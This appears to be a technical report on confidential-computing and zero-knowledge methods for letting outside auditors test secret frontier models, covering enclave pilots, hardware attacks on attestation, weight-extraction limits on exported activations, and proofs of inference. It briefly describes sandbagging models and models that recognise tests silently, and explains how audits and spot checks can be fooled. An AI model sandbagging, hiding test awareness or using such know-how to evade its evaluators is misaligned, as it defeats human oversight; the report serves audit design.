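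The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, either party may launch and pay for the enclave, which gives that party no extra privilege except the power to switch it off. Both parties then request an attestation report. After checking it, they upload their files through encrypted connections and review each other's code. PySyft runs nothing until both parties approve.

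In the pilot, Google streamed the model's weights into the enclave, where Google's serving software loaded them and answered the prompts. AVERI encrypted the prompts beforehand and decrypted the answers, and its staff judged whether they were acceptable. The Singapore AI Safety Institute later tested the same model with a private set of prompts designed to elicit harmful content in Singapore's context. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

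The pilot's main purpose was to keep test questions out of future training data. Trask and colleagues cite earlier work that found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. If an evaluator relies on a developer's promise not to store prompts, a misconfigured log could still record them, whereas the enclave should leave no readable log. The technical report contains no scores, so the pilot provides evidence about the procedure but not about how safely the model behaves.

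### Weights inside, text outside

The pilot tested only the model's answers, although all the weights were in the enclave's memory while AVERI's prompts ran. AVERI had roughly the same access as an API customer, but its prompts were much better protected.

The software that the parties had agreed to run limited which audit techniques could be used. Google's serving program took in prompts and returned text. The enclave blocks an auditor from attaching a debugger from outside to read the activations, so any technique has to be part of the approved code. To run a deception probe, for example, the parties would have had to approve a version of the program that applies the probe during the forward pass and returns its scores. A probe uses only elementary operations of the kind that an agreed list of functions would include. Steering and gradient-based attacks would need their own additions to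 the program. The H100 can perform all of these computations.

The approved code also determines what data leaves the enclave. If it returned enough raw activations, the evaluator could reconstruct weight matrices, as they could on a remote research service, so the developer must make the same decisions about which exports to allow.

The hardware limits the size of the model. The 140 GB example model would not fit on one H100, although a four-bit version would. Full fine-tuning with Adam would be limited to at most 5 billion weights, before counting activations. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the system to clusters of many GPUs, which the largest models require. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* noted in 2024 that using many GPUs adds a risk, because the timing of messages between them could reveal proprietary information about the model.

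### What AVERI had to take on trust

AVERI could not inspect some of Google's proprietary code, and the list of permitted functions did not cover that code either. To let AVERI check everything, Google would have had to run Gemini using only components from open-source libraries, which the partners judged too large an engineering job for the project. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement, but it could not establish from the code alone that every part of the program kept the prompts inside the enclave.

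The builds were not fully reproducible either. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build uses private signing keys as an input, so nobody else can reproduce its hash.

The most awkward limitation is that Google both owned the model and provided the cloud. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against them. In this pilot, the partners also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, so Google supplied part of the proof that it couldn't see AVERI's prompts. An independent host or verifier would have given AVERI stronger evidence.

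In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) tell the public without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report supports only the narrower claim that the pilot made accidental leaks much less likely and deliberate snooping harder. AVERI still had to trust Google not to abuse its position.

Trask and colleagues regard human coordination as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing time. Lawyers have to draw up agreements, engineers have to review code, and any new technique would need a fresh review. They hope that standard software will eventually reduce the checks to something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. That could work for benchmarks, where the code changes little between audits, but it would be harder for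 an auditor who writes a new analysis every day in response to the last result.

### Attestable Audits and the cost of an enclave

An audit in an enclave does not by itself show that the public later gets the same model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a protocol that lets users check this. The developer and the auditor load the encrypted model, audit code and test data into an enclave. The enclave runs the code and publishes one overall result in a public log, with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the data. The developer then serves the model from another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and does not start if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed proof that the audited model produced it.

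Their prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves have no GPU, so the researchers stored the model at four bits per weight and ran it on CPUs. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and toxicity.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
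| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit model | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary cores, mainly because it needed a larger machine. It ran only about 10 per cent more slowly. Running without a GPU added far more to the cost. The paper's introduction puts the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the prices in its results give a ratio of about 48. The lower figure is for ordinary cores outside the enclave.

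At these rates, an auditor who wanted 30,000 answers of 100 tokens each would pay $174 and wait 19 days. The GPU would produce them in about four hours for less than $4. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of under 5 per cent for the H100, but report no measurement from the Gemini pilot.

Compressing the model also affects what the audit proves. The protocol can certify that a four-bit model came from a particular full-size model, and Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the four-bit model as a valid approximation of an audit of the full-size one. But the two models' scores on the knowledge test differed by 7.5 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to the lower precision and a difference in context size. A dangerous ability could be weaker in the compressed model that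 the auditor tests than in the full-size model that customers use.

### Attacks on the hardware

Every guarantee so far depends on attackers being unable to extract the chip's secrets. In 2025, researchers published several attacks in which someone with physical access to a server inserts a device between the memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to how current enclaves encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can learn from repetitions. Fixing this requires changing the processor itself.

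TEE.fail worked against recent Intel and AMD enclaves, including Intel TDX, the technology in the Gemini pilot's main processor. SecurityWeek reports that it also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation, because that relies on the enclave in the main processor. The researchers extracted keys used for attestation, which is more serious than reading one server's memory because someone who holds such a key can sign a false report that an unprotected machine is a genuine enclave running the approved code. The report would pass the auditor's checks, and the auditor would send the prompts to the attacker.

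Intel and AMD do not regard this as a flaw they need to fix, because they consider physical attacks of this type out of scope (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025; AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). AMD plans no mitigations. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that these would probably be expensive. It also reports no evidence that anyone has used the attack outside the laboratory.

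Guarded data centres make physical attacks harder for outsiders, but the operator can still open its own servers, so who is at risk depends on who hosts the enclave. Gemini's weights stayed in Google's cloud, where Google already controlled physical access, so these attacks mainly threatened the evaluators' prompts. If an evaluator had hosted the enclave, they would have threatened Google's weights. Schnabl and colleagues consider running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. This makes a result harder to fake, but it weakens secrecy, because breaking one enclave is enough to leak both the weights and the test.

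Some attacks do not require physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. TDXRay, another 2026 project, showed that a malicious host could infer private data by observing which parts of memory an Intel enclave uses. In its own *TDXRay*, AMD classes these techniques as already known and out of scope for its enclaves. Intel replies in its *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent the leak by following its guidance for the code inside the enclave. An auditor who accepts that answer would also have to check that the approved code follows the guidance. In the Gemini pilot, that code included the proprietary parts that AVERI could not inspect.

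## Probing and steering inside an enclave

The enclave in the Gemini pilot held all the model's weights but returned only text. It could have returned more if Google and AVERI had approved a program that also recorded or altered activations. Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, has designed an audit system around such a program and tested part of it on a large open-weight model in 2026.

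### Four instruments and a controlled exit

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which summarises the proposal, is about properties that black-box tests cannot reliably detect: suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms and hazardous knowledge that a developer has failed to remove. In earlier experiments, transcripts from the sandbagging model Cedar looked like those of an honest weak model, and a single fine-tuning step restored much of the biology knowledge that unlearning had supposedly deleted from Llama 3 8B. Apollo Research (2026) adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought, in which case reading the chain will not reveal that it did.

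In Pour Demain's design, the model runs in an enclave and the auditor's requests go through a standard instrumentation interface, which provides measurements but never the raw weights. An egress pipeline checks every result before it leaves and limits how much of the model anyone could reconstruct from the results.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists four instruments: activation capture, activation steering, input gradients and expert-routing analysis. Routing analysis applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many alternative feed-forward networks ("experts") and a small router picks a few of them for each token. For instance, an auditor could check whether a model uses different experts when a prompt looks like a test. Fine-tuning is not on the list, although it gave the clearest evidence about both Cedar and the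 unlearned biology models.

Because an enclave blocks debuggers, the probing and steering instruments have to be part of the program that both parties approve. A standard interface could speed up approval, because the parties would review the instruments once and then review only the settings of each request, such as which layer to record. This would ease the human coordination that Trask and colleagues found to be the main bottleneck.

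The proposal includes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, so that more developers will find one they can accept. Who controls the machine matters because the host is best placed to attack the hardware. An independent host has less reason to attack it, but both parties then depend on that host's security.

### The test on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain ran its test on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights according to McCann-Sayles and Verma, or 754 billion according to Fixstars' *Optimizing Inference Performance for the Open-Weight LLM GLM-5.1* (2026). The enclave had eight H200 GPUs with a total of 1.13 TB of memory. At two bytes per weight, the model would need 1.5 TB, so the test must have used a compressed version, presumably with one byte per weight.

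The probing and steering instruments came from vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. Like IBM's plug-in, it extends the vLLM serving engine. An auditor sends an ordinary prompt with extra settings that specify which layers to record or supply a vector to add. The tool can steer one prompt in a batch while recording another.

vllm-lens works only on the residual stream. That is enough for probes, steering and activation oracles, and for collecting the data to train an SAE. It does not show attention patterns or the inputs and outputs of individual weight matrices. It has no backward pass either, so it cannot compute gradients or fine-tune the model. Of Pour Demain's four instruments, vllm-lens therefore supplies capture and steering, while routing analysis and input gradients need further code. The tool also returns recorded activations to whoever sent the prompt,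 so any limit on exports has to come from the software around it.

According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, Pour Demain showed that vllm-lens can run in an enclave and demonstrated its access controls. Both write for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave platform Pour Demain used. Their post reports running times but no audit findings and no attempt to extract weights through the interface. The test used GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, so there were no secret weights to protect.

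*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls the underlying enclave technology "production-ready" but says the instrumentation layer is a design that still "requires implementation and empirical validation". "Production-ready" seems generous, given that researchers extracted attestation keys from current hardware in 2025. The test with vllm-lens provides a working start for two instruments in that layer, but it does not show that the egress pipeline would stop an auditor trying to copy a secret model. The paper proposes a pilot facility of limited scope as the next step.

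The delay extends beyond Pour Demain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds broad agreement among researchers that secure infrastructure can support deeper outside audits, but it also finds that organisations have put less of this infrastructure in place than is possible. One missing piece is the software that Trask and colleagues want for hiding a model's architecture from the auditor. An interface that returns whole activation vectors would make the architecture harder to hide.

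### Why the instruments multiply the cost of encryption

Running in the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7 per cent in ordinary use and by 33.4 per cent with vllm-lens attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give times in seconds, which appear to come from a second, unnamed model.

| Set-up | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM, recorded commands | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
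| Ordinary vLLM, separate commands | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| vllm-lens, separate commands | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

GPUs do the arithmetic, but the main processor sends them a command for each operation, and a single output token takes hundreds of these commands. To save time, vLLM normally records the whole sequence once as a CUDA graph and replays it with one command per token.

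vllm-lens cannot use these recordings. It attaches hooks to the model, which are small pieces of Python code that copy the activations as each layer runs. A replay takes place entirely on the GPU and would skip the Python code. The tool therefore switches the recordings off, and the processor has to send every command separately.

In an enclave, each of those commands must cross an encrypted link. The GPU is not allowed to read the processor's private memory, so the processor encrypts the command and copies it to a shared staging area, where the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured the delay, also for Tinfoil. Confidential mode roughly doubled the time to issue one operation on H200s and multiplied it by 3.5 on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. If a token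 needs 1,000 operations and none of the delays overlap with other work, the extra time on a B300 adds up to 19 milliseconds per token. With a recording, the processor incurs the delay roughly once per token instead of 1,000 times.

As the middle row of the table shows, ordinary vLLM slows down by 33.1 per cent in the enclave even without recordings or hooks. The hooks account for only a few percentage points.

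These percentages leave out most of the slowdown an auditor would see, because they compare each set-up with the same set-up outside the enclave. Switching off the recordings makes the model about 3.6 times slower even without encryption. At the rates in the table, a batch of prompts that takes an hour on ordinary vLLM would take 3.5 hours with vllm-lens and 4.9 hours with vllm-lens in an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesign of vllm-lens, which nobody had built when they wrote, could avoid some of this slowdown. An auditor who probes layer 40, for example, needs separate commands only for that layer, so vLLM could replay recordings for the other 79.

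Earlier measurements of ordinary use agree with the low figure for GLM-5.1. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for most queries, caused mainly by moving data and hardly at all by computation on the GPU. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports a slowdown of less than 1 per cent for a model with 32 billion weights and prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

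However, the slowdown can be much greater on newer chips and for small jobs. Verma and Drean ran the Kimi K2.6 model on eight B300s with ordinary vLLM. The delay between output tokens rose by 118 per cent with a single short request at a time, but by 49 per cent with 32 long requests at once, because the GPUs did more computing for each command. Confidential mode will therefore slow an auditor who reads each answer before writing the next prompt more than an automated audit that runs hundreds of prompts together. In some tests, engines adapted to confidential mode reduced the slowdown in ordinary use to about 1 per cent. The company ran most of these benchmarks only once per setting.

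Splitting a model over several GPUs adds further delay because the GPUs have to exchange partial results, typically twice per layer. Verma and Drean measured an extra 9 to 13 microseconds per small exchange on H200s, which adds 1.4 to 2.1 milliseconds per token for a model with 80 layers.

In confidential mode, the H200s isolate the group of GPUs from other users but do not encrypt the links between them, so the partial results, which are activations, travel in readable form. B300s encrypt the links. An auditor or developer worried about someone with physical access to the machine would have reason to prefer the newer chips, despite the longer delays.

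### Training inside the enclave

Training an SAE moves a lot of data, but the encrypted link need not be an obstacle. The activations from one layer over a billion tokens take up about 16 TB. The usual fast method of moving data from the processor's memory to a GPU carries 55.7 GB per second on a B300 system, so the transfer would take five minutes. In confidential mode, Verma and Drean measured only 4 to 11 GB per second for this method, which would take 25 to 68 minutes. A method that is normally slower kept most of its speed, at 15 GB per second, and would take 18 minutes. All of these times are short compared with the time needed for the forward passes that produce the activations.

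Work that repeatedly sends data across the link slows down far more. Park, Thans and colleagues (2026) measured a throughput overhead of more than 150 per cent when a model was too large for the GPU and part of it had to move in and out of the processor's memory. An auditor should therefore rent enough GPU memory for the whole model and train the SAE on the GPUs that already hold the activations.

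Fine-tuning also runs in an enclave, with a moderate loss of speed. When Verma and Drean trained Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s, throughput fell by 21.0 per cent with full fine-tuning and 29.7 per cent with LoRA. A job that takes ten hours outside the enclave would therefore take 12.7 hours with full fine-tuning and 14.2 hours with LoRA. For a model with 31 billion weights on eight H200s, the losses were 18.0 and 32.3 per cent. LoRA loses a larger share because it does less arithmetic per step, while the processor still has to send most of the same commands. Pour Demain could therefore add fine-tuning to its four instruments without waiting for new hardware.

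### How many vectors give away a matrix

The developer cares less about speed than about whether someone could rebuild the weights from the exported results. For a single weight matrix, one can determine this by counting the equations the results give for its entries.

Suppose an auditor sees that a 2×2 weight matrix W maps (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (1, 2) to (4, 6). The auditor can work out all four weights from these two pairs. If the first row of W is (a, b), then a + b = 3 and a + 2b = 4, so b = 1 and a = 2. If the second row is (c, d), then c + d = 3 and c + 2d = 6, so d = 3 and c = 0.

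By the same count, 8,192 pairs are enough to determine a square matrix in the example model. The matrix has about 67 million unknown weights, and each pair of an input x and its output y = Wx gives 8,192 equations, one for each row. If the inputs are the columns of X and the outputs are the columns of Y, then Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹ as long as the inputs are linearly independent. At two bytes per number, the pairs take up 268 MB, twice the size of the matrix.

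An auditor could collect this many pairs by accident. Every token that passes through the model produces one pair for each matrix, so a text of about 6,000 words produces 8,192 pairs per matrix. An accurate solution would take more text than this minimum, because activations on natural text often lie close to a smaller set of directions and two-byte numbers contain rounding errors. But audits commonly use millions of tokens, so the extra text required gives the developer little protection.

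A probe score reveals far less. The probe reduces the vector h of 8,192 activations to one number, w·h + b, so an auditor who receives one score per prompt gets one equation instead of 8,192. Even if each equation were linear in the weights of W, the auditor would need 67 million prompts, or 18 years at 10,000 prompts a day. The equations are actually harder to solve, because h is unknown and depends on the weights of every earlier layer. Scores for 10,000 prompts take up 20 KB, which is too little for any analysis to recover a 134 MB matrix.

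This protection depends on limiting the number of probes as well as the size of each result. A dishonest auditor could submit a "probe" with w = (1, 0, 0, …), which returns the first activation. With 8,192 such probes on the same prompt, one for each activation, the auditor would have the complete vector. The function σ, which maps the score to between 0 and 1, does not prevent this because anyone can invert it. Rounding helps because a probe that returns only "deceptive" or "not deceptive" reveals one bit, though the auditor then cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one.

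A byte limit also doesn't protect small secrets, such as the model's width and number of layers, because they fit into a few bytes.

### Vectors taken around a whole layer

The argument about matrices applies only if a thief has the vectors immediately before and after the same matrix. vllm-lens reads the residual stream between layers, and recovering the matrices from those vectors is much harder. Each layer applies several matrices with nonlinear steps between them, and also uses the vectors of earlier tokens.

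A layer of width one shows why it is hard to recover weights from a layer's inputs and outputs. Let its output be y = x + w₂ × max(0, w₁x), where w₁ and w₂ are unknown. If w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, every positive input x gives 7x. Any other pair of positive weights whose product is 6, such as 1 and 6, gives the same result. For negative inputs, the layer returns x whenever w₁ is positive, so more measurements would not determine the weights. The unknown weights in a real layer also multiply each other, so inverting a matrix can't recover them.

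But a thief could use any weights that produce the same outputs as the originals. A standard way to look for such weights is to train a new layer to imitate the recorded inputs and outputs. One layer of a model like Llama 3 70B has about 856 million weights. Recording the vectors that enter and leave the layer provides that many equations after roughly 104,000 tokens, or 3.4 GB of data. We can't tell from this count whether training on that much data would produce a good copy. An auditor who exported the 16 TB needed for an SAE, plus another 16 TB from the next layer, would have about 10,000 times as many examples.

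A thief who knows what every layer should produce can also imitate each layer separately, which is easier than imitating the whole model from its text. The lack of a simple solution therefore supports allowing small exports of residual-stream vectors, but not large ones.

The two ends of the model need stricter rules. Before the first layer, each token's residual stream is that token's row in the input table, so exporting it for every vocabulary entry would reveal the whole table, which is 2.1 GB of the weights. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector in a way that an outsider can largely reproduce, then multiplies it by the final matrix to get the logits. Logits alone determine that matrix only up to an unknown square matrix, but adding the last layer's vectors removes the ambiguity. Logits and vectors for 8,192 tokens total 2.2 GB. An interface could let auditors export large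 amounts of either logits or last-layer vectors, but not both.

Steering also makes extraction easier, because an auditor who can add vectors can change a layer's input in one direction at a time and observe the effect on the output. The egress pipeline therefore has to account for which instruments an auditor has used together, as well as how much data each returned.

### What has to leave for each technique

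For nearly every technique, the auditor can run the intensive computation inside the enclave and export a small result. The sizes below are for the example model, except in the routing row, which assumes 256 experts per layer, of which the router selects eight.

| Technique | Stays in the enclave | Small export | Raw export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit analysis | Full logits | 2 bytes per answer | 256 KB per token |
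| Probing | Activations and the probe | 20 KB for 10,000 statements | 164 MB for 10,000 statements |
| Steering | The vector and altered activations | Text | 16 KB per token and layer |
| Expert routing | The router's scores | 8 bytes per token and layer | 512 bytes per token and layer |
| SAE training | Activations and the SAE | 80 bytes per token for 20 features | 16 TB for one layer |
| Gradient-based attack | Gradients and the input table | A 20-token string and the answer | 328 KB of gradients per step |
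| Fine-tuning | The changed weights | Text and the average loss | 140 GB of weights |

Probing loses little if only the probe's scores can leave the enclave. The auditor can send in labelled statements, have the enclave train the probe on them, and receive its scores on new prompts. One score per token would be better than one per prompt and would still take up only two bytes per token. With per-token scores, an auditor could notice, for example, that a supposed deception probe reacts to double negatives, as the probes in the sandbagging game did.

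The probe's coefficients are a less obvious risk. They occupy only 16 KB, but the enclave computes them from activations, and they can reveal those activations if the training set is small enough. The same is true of a steering vector made by subtracting one average activation from another. With one prompt on each side, the steering vector is the exact difference between two activation vectors. The developer can keep the coefficients and steering vectors inside the enclave, where the auditor can still use them, or release them only if they come from at least several hundred prompts.

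An auditor who wants to try many kinds of probe may still prefer to export raw vectors, since every new idea otherwise needs another run in the enclave. As a compromise, the software could multiply each vector by a fixed random matrix, kept secret inside the enclave, and export perhaps 512 numbers instead of 8,192. This would shrink the data for the deception probe from 164 MB to 10 MB and hide the model's width. Simple classifiers often still work on data compressed this way, but they lose some accuracy, and the auditor would have to measure that loss first.

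SAEs have to be trained inside the enclave, because no reasonable limit would let 16 TB of activations leave. Whether the auditor may take away the finished autoencoder is harder to decide. An auditor with both its decoder and the feature lists could rebuild approximate activations, which in effect gives them a compressed copy at 80 bytes per token instead of 16 KB. If the decoder stays inside, the auditor has only feature numbers and strengths, but can still work out what a feature means by sending in text and seeing where the feature is active.

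Routing data can also leave the enclave safely on its own, because the list of chosen experts reveals little about the weights. But the router is itself a matrix, with 2.1 million weights in this example, and anyone with both its full scores and its input vectors could recover it from about 8,192 tokens.

In a gradient-based attack, the enclave can run the whole search and return only the best string it found and the model's answer to it. A developer may worry more about that string than about the gradients, because it is a working attack on the model. Limiting how many bytes leave the enclave can't remove that risk, so the parties have to agree in advance who may see a successful attack and when.

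Any limit also has to cover all audits of a model together. Two auditors who each export 4,096 input and output vectors from the same matrix could combine them and solve for the weights, even if each stayed within their own limit.

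## Zero-knowledge proofs and encrypted computation

An auditor who uses an enclave has to trust that nobody has extracted the chip's keys. Cryptographic protocols rely on mathematics instead of hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it ran a computation correctly on secret weights. Secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption can also hide the auditor's prompts, because the computers process data they cannot read. An enclave needs far less computation than any of these methods, but proofs became much faster during 2026.

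### An audit with ZkAudit

In ZkAudit, the protocol in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the developer first commits to the training data and the weights by publishing their hashes. The hashes reveal neither, but no other data or weights would match them. The developer then proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. Finally, the auditor sends an audit function F(data, weights), and the developer runs it and returns the answer with a proof. This second proof includes the hash of the weights, so the developer can't secretly run the audit on another model.

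Suppose an audit function F counts how many of 1,000 fixed questions the model answers correctly. The auditor receives a number, such as 640, and learns nothing else about the weights. But the proof would be just as valid if F returned the first weight matrix. A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the output, so the developer has to inspect each audit function before running it.

The developer therefore sees the test, so the auditor's half of the mutual privacy problem remains unsolved. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against an attacker who has tampered with the training data. A valid proof does not guarantee that F is a good audit, because if the model sandbagged on the 1,000 questions, the proof certifies a misleading score.

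### Checking a sum without adding it up

An auditor could check a computation by repeating it, but that requires the weights. Several proof systems for language models instead use the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a very large sum, such as the sums that make up a matrix multiplication, to a claim about one value.

For example, suppose a developer claims that f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy adds up to 11 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1. The developer sends g(t) = f(t, 0) + f(t, 1) = 5t + 3. The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11, picks a random number, say 7, and calculates g(7) = 38. The developer then sends q(t) = f(7, t) = 10t + 14, and the auditor checks that q(0) + q(1) = 14 + 24 = 38. The auditor picks a second random number, say 4, and now needs only one value of f. The commitment lets the auditor confirm that f(7, 4) = 54, which equals q(4).

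A developer who claimed 12 would have to send a false line, such as 6t + 3. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value at the auditor's random number (here 45 instead of 38). The developer then has to defend that wrong value in the next round, and finally fails the check against the commitment. Real systems choose the random number from so many possibilities that a lucky guess is practically impossible. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a sum over all 67 million entries of a square matrix in the example model takes only 26 rounds.

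Nonlinear steps, such as softmax and rounding, don't reduce to sums of products, so many systems instead prove that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times for four models with between one and two billion weights and inputs of 512 tokens. Proving all the multiplications by weight matrices took 4 to 6 seconds per model, while softmax took 56 to 64 per cent of the total proving time.

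### Proofs for models of 32 and 400 billion weights

Early proofs were too slow for most audits. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion weights, and another, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds for a forward pass on a model with 13 billion. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) still called proofs for models with tens of billions of weights computationally prohibitive. Two systems published by November have made that judgement out of date.

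*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, at a cost of about 6 cents. The proof covers every generated token, including the random draws used in sampling and the decision to stop. It is 141 MB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals some values that depend on the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights completely, so Sable is meant for open-weight models.

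The other system, FlashProve, hides the weights. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 19 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Proving takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model in ordinary serving software.

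Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prototype for checking which AI model wrote a text handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, works only on mixture-of-experts models, and reveals the model's architecture. The time a proof takes could also leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left for later work.

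### The committed model and the deployed one

Sable and FlashProve both prove the computation of an integer version of the model and specify exactly how each step rounds, because a proof needs a single correct result. Ordinary serving software uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently depending on the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

The integer version behaves slightly differently from the original model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. For two Qwen3 models, the versions' scores on a general knowledge test differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. That is close enough for many capability tests, but an auditor measuring how often a rare answer occurs, such as one that appears once in 100,000 tries, may get quite different figures from the two versions.

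A valid proof, like an audit in an enclave, does not by itself show that customers get the audited model. To show this, the developer would also have to prove that its replies to customers come from the model that matches the same commitment. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes proving which version is running as technically tractable and commercially useful.

Such proofs would require the developer to serve the integer version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software with FlashProve's integer model. No reply matched the integer model's top choice at every token, so an honest provider using floating-point software would fail a strict check. FlashProve has a more tolerant rule that accepts some other tokens, but this rule gives a weaker guarantee. FlashProve's main benchmark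 checked only one generated token per request, although the software can check them all.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the serving software unchanged and proving randomly chosen pieces of its computation, with an allowance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering this threshold from 50 to 10 per cent raises the number of pieces from 315 to 2,073. The method would catch a provider that regularly substitutes a much cheaper model. Song does not claim that it would catch small changes to the output, and a developer might need to change only a few tokens to hide one dangerous answer.

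*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a spot check that needs even less computation and takes about 12 milliseconds to verify. However, each proof includes some of the model's weights and activations, so repeated checks would gradually reveal a closed model.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs also leave a gap in audits of agents, because they cover the transformer's computation for one inference but not the tools the model calls. A provider that runs those tools could fabricate a search result and change what the agent does next, even if every proof of the model's own computation is valid.

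### Fixed tests, probes and exploration

Zero-knowledge proofs work best for tests with fixed questions and short results. South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, uses them to prove claims about a model's performance and fairness. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends them for on-demand audits that must rely on cryptography alone. It instead recommends checking samples for continuous, high-volume work and using enclaves when the parties are willing to trust the hardware.

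Exploration is harder because the developer runs the computation and each new question needs a new proof. Sable's own serving engine computes a 4,096-token request in 1.86 seconds, but proving that computation takes 92.5 seconds. An auditor who wants a different operation, such as reading layer 40 instead of sampling text, has to wait for someone to write and check the equations for it. The auditing agent in AuditBench ran up to 100 prompts at a time and used the answers to choose its next step, which would be slow if each answer needed a proof first.

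An auditor could query the model without proofs and request them afterwards. If the developer committed to the weights and fixed the randomness in advance, it can still prove that an old reply is genuine. If the developer had falsified 50 of 1,000 replies, an auditor who requested proofs for 100 replies chosen at random would have a more than 99 per cent chance of detecting at least one false reply. If only one reply were false, the auditor would miss it 90 per cent of the time, and replacing a single dangerous answer with a refusal could change the audit's conclusion.

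Several white-box techniques would add little computation to a proof. A proof of text generation already covers the logits, so the developer could also prove the probability of one answer. A probe at layer 40 needs 8,192 extra multiplications per token, compared with about 70 billion for the example model, and steering needs only an addition. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and commits to the activations between layers, where a probe could conveniently be attached. Sable and FlashProve prove only ordinary inference, so a developer would have to build support for these techniques. The developer would also see the probe.

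If a gradient-based attack finds a string that makes the model comply, the developer needs to prove only one ordinary forward pass to establish the failure, not the search that found the string. But if the developer reports that the search found nothing, the auditor has no evidence that the search ran properly unless the proof covers all of it, including the backward passes.

### Proofs of backward passes and fine-tuning

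Proofs of training exist. The first part of ZkAudit needs one to show how the weights came from the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the field as early work and says that systems such as Kaizen, which combines proofs of many training steps, are essential for getting beyond toy workloads.

*zkLLMPoT* is described in its title as a proof of training and includes models of up to 13 billion weights, for which proving a 512-token input takes 131 seconds. However, its breakdown of proving time lists only parts of the forward pass, so these times do not show that anyone has proved a backward pass through a model that large. Researchers have also built proofs for LoRA fine-tuning, but only for models of up to about 13 billion weights.

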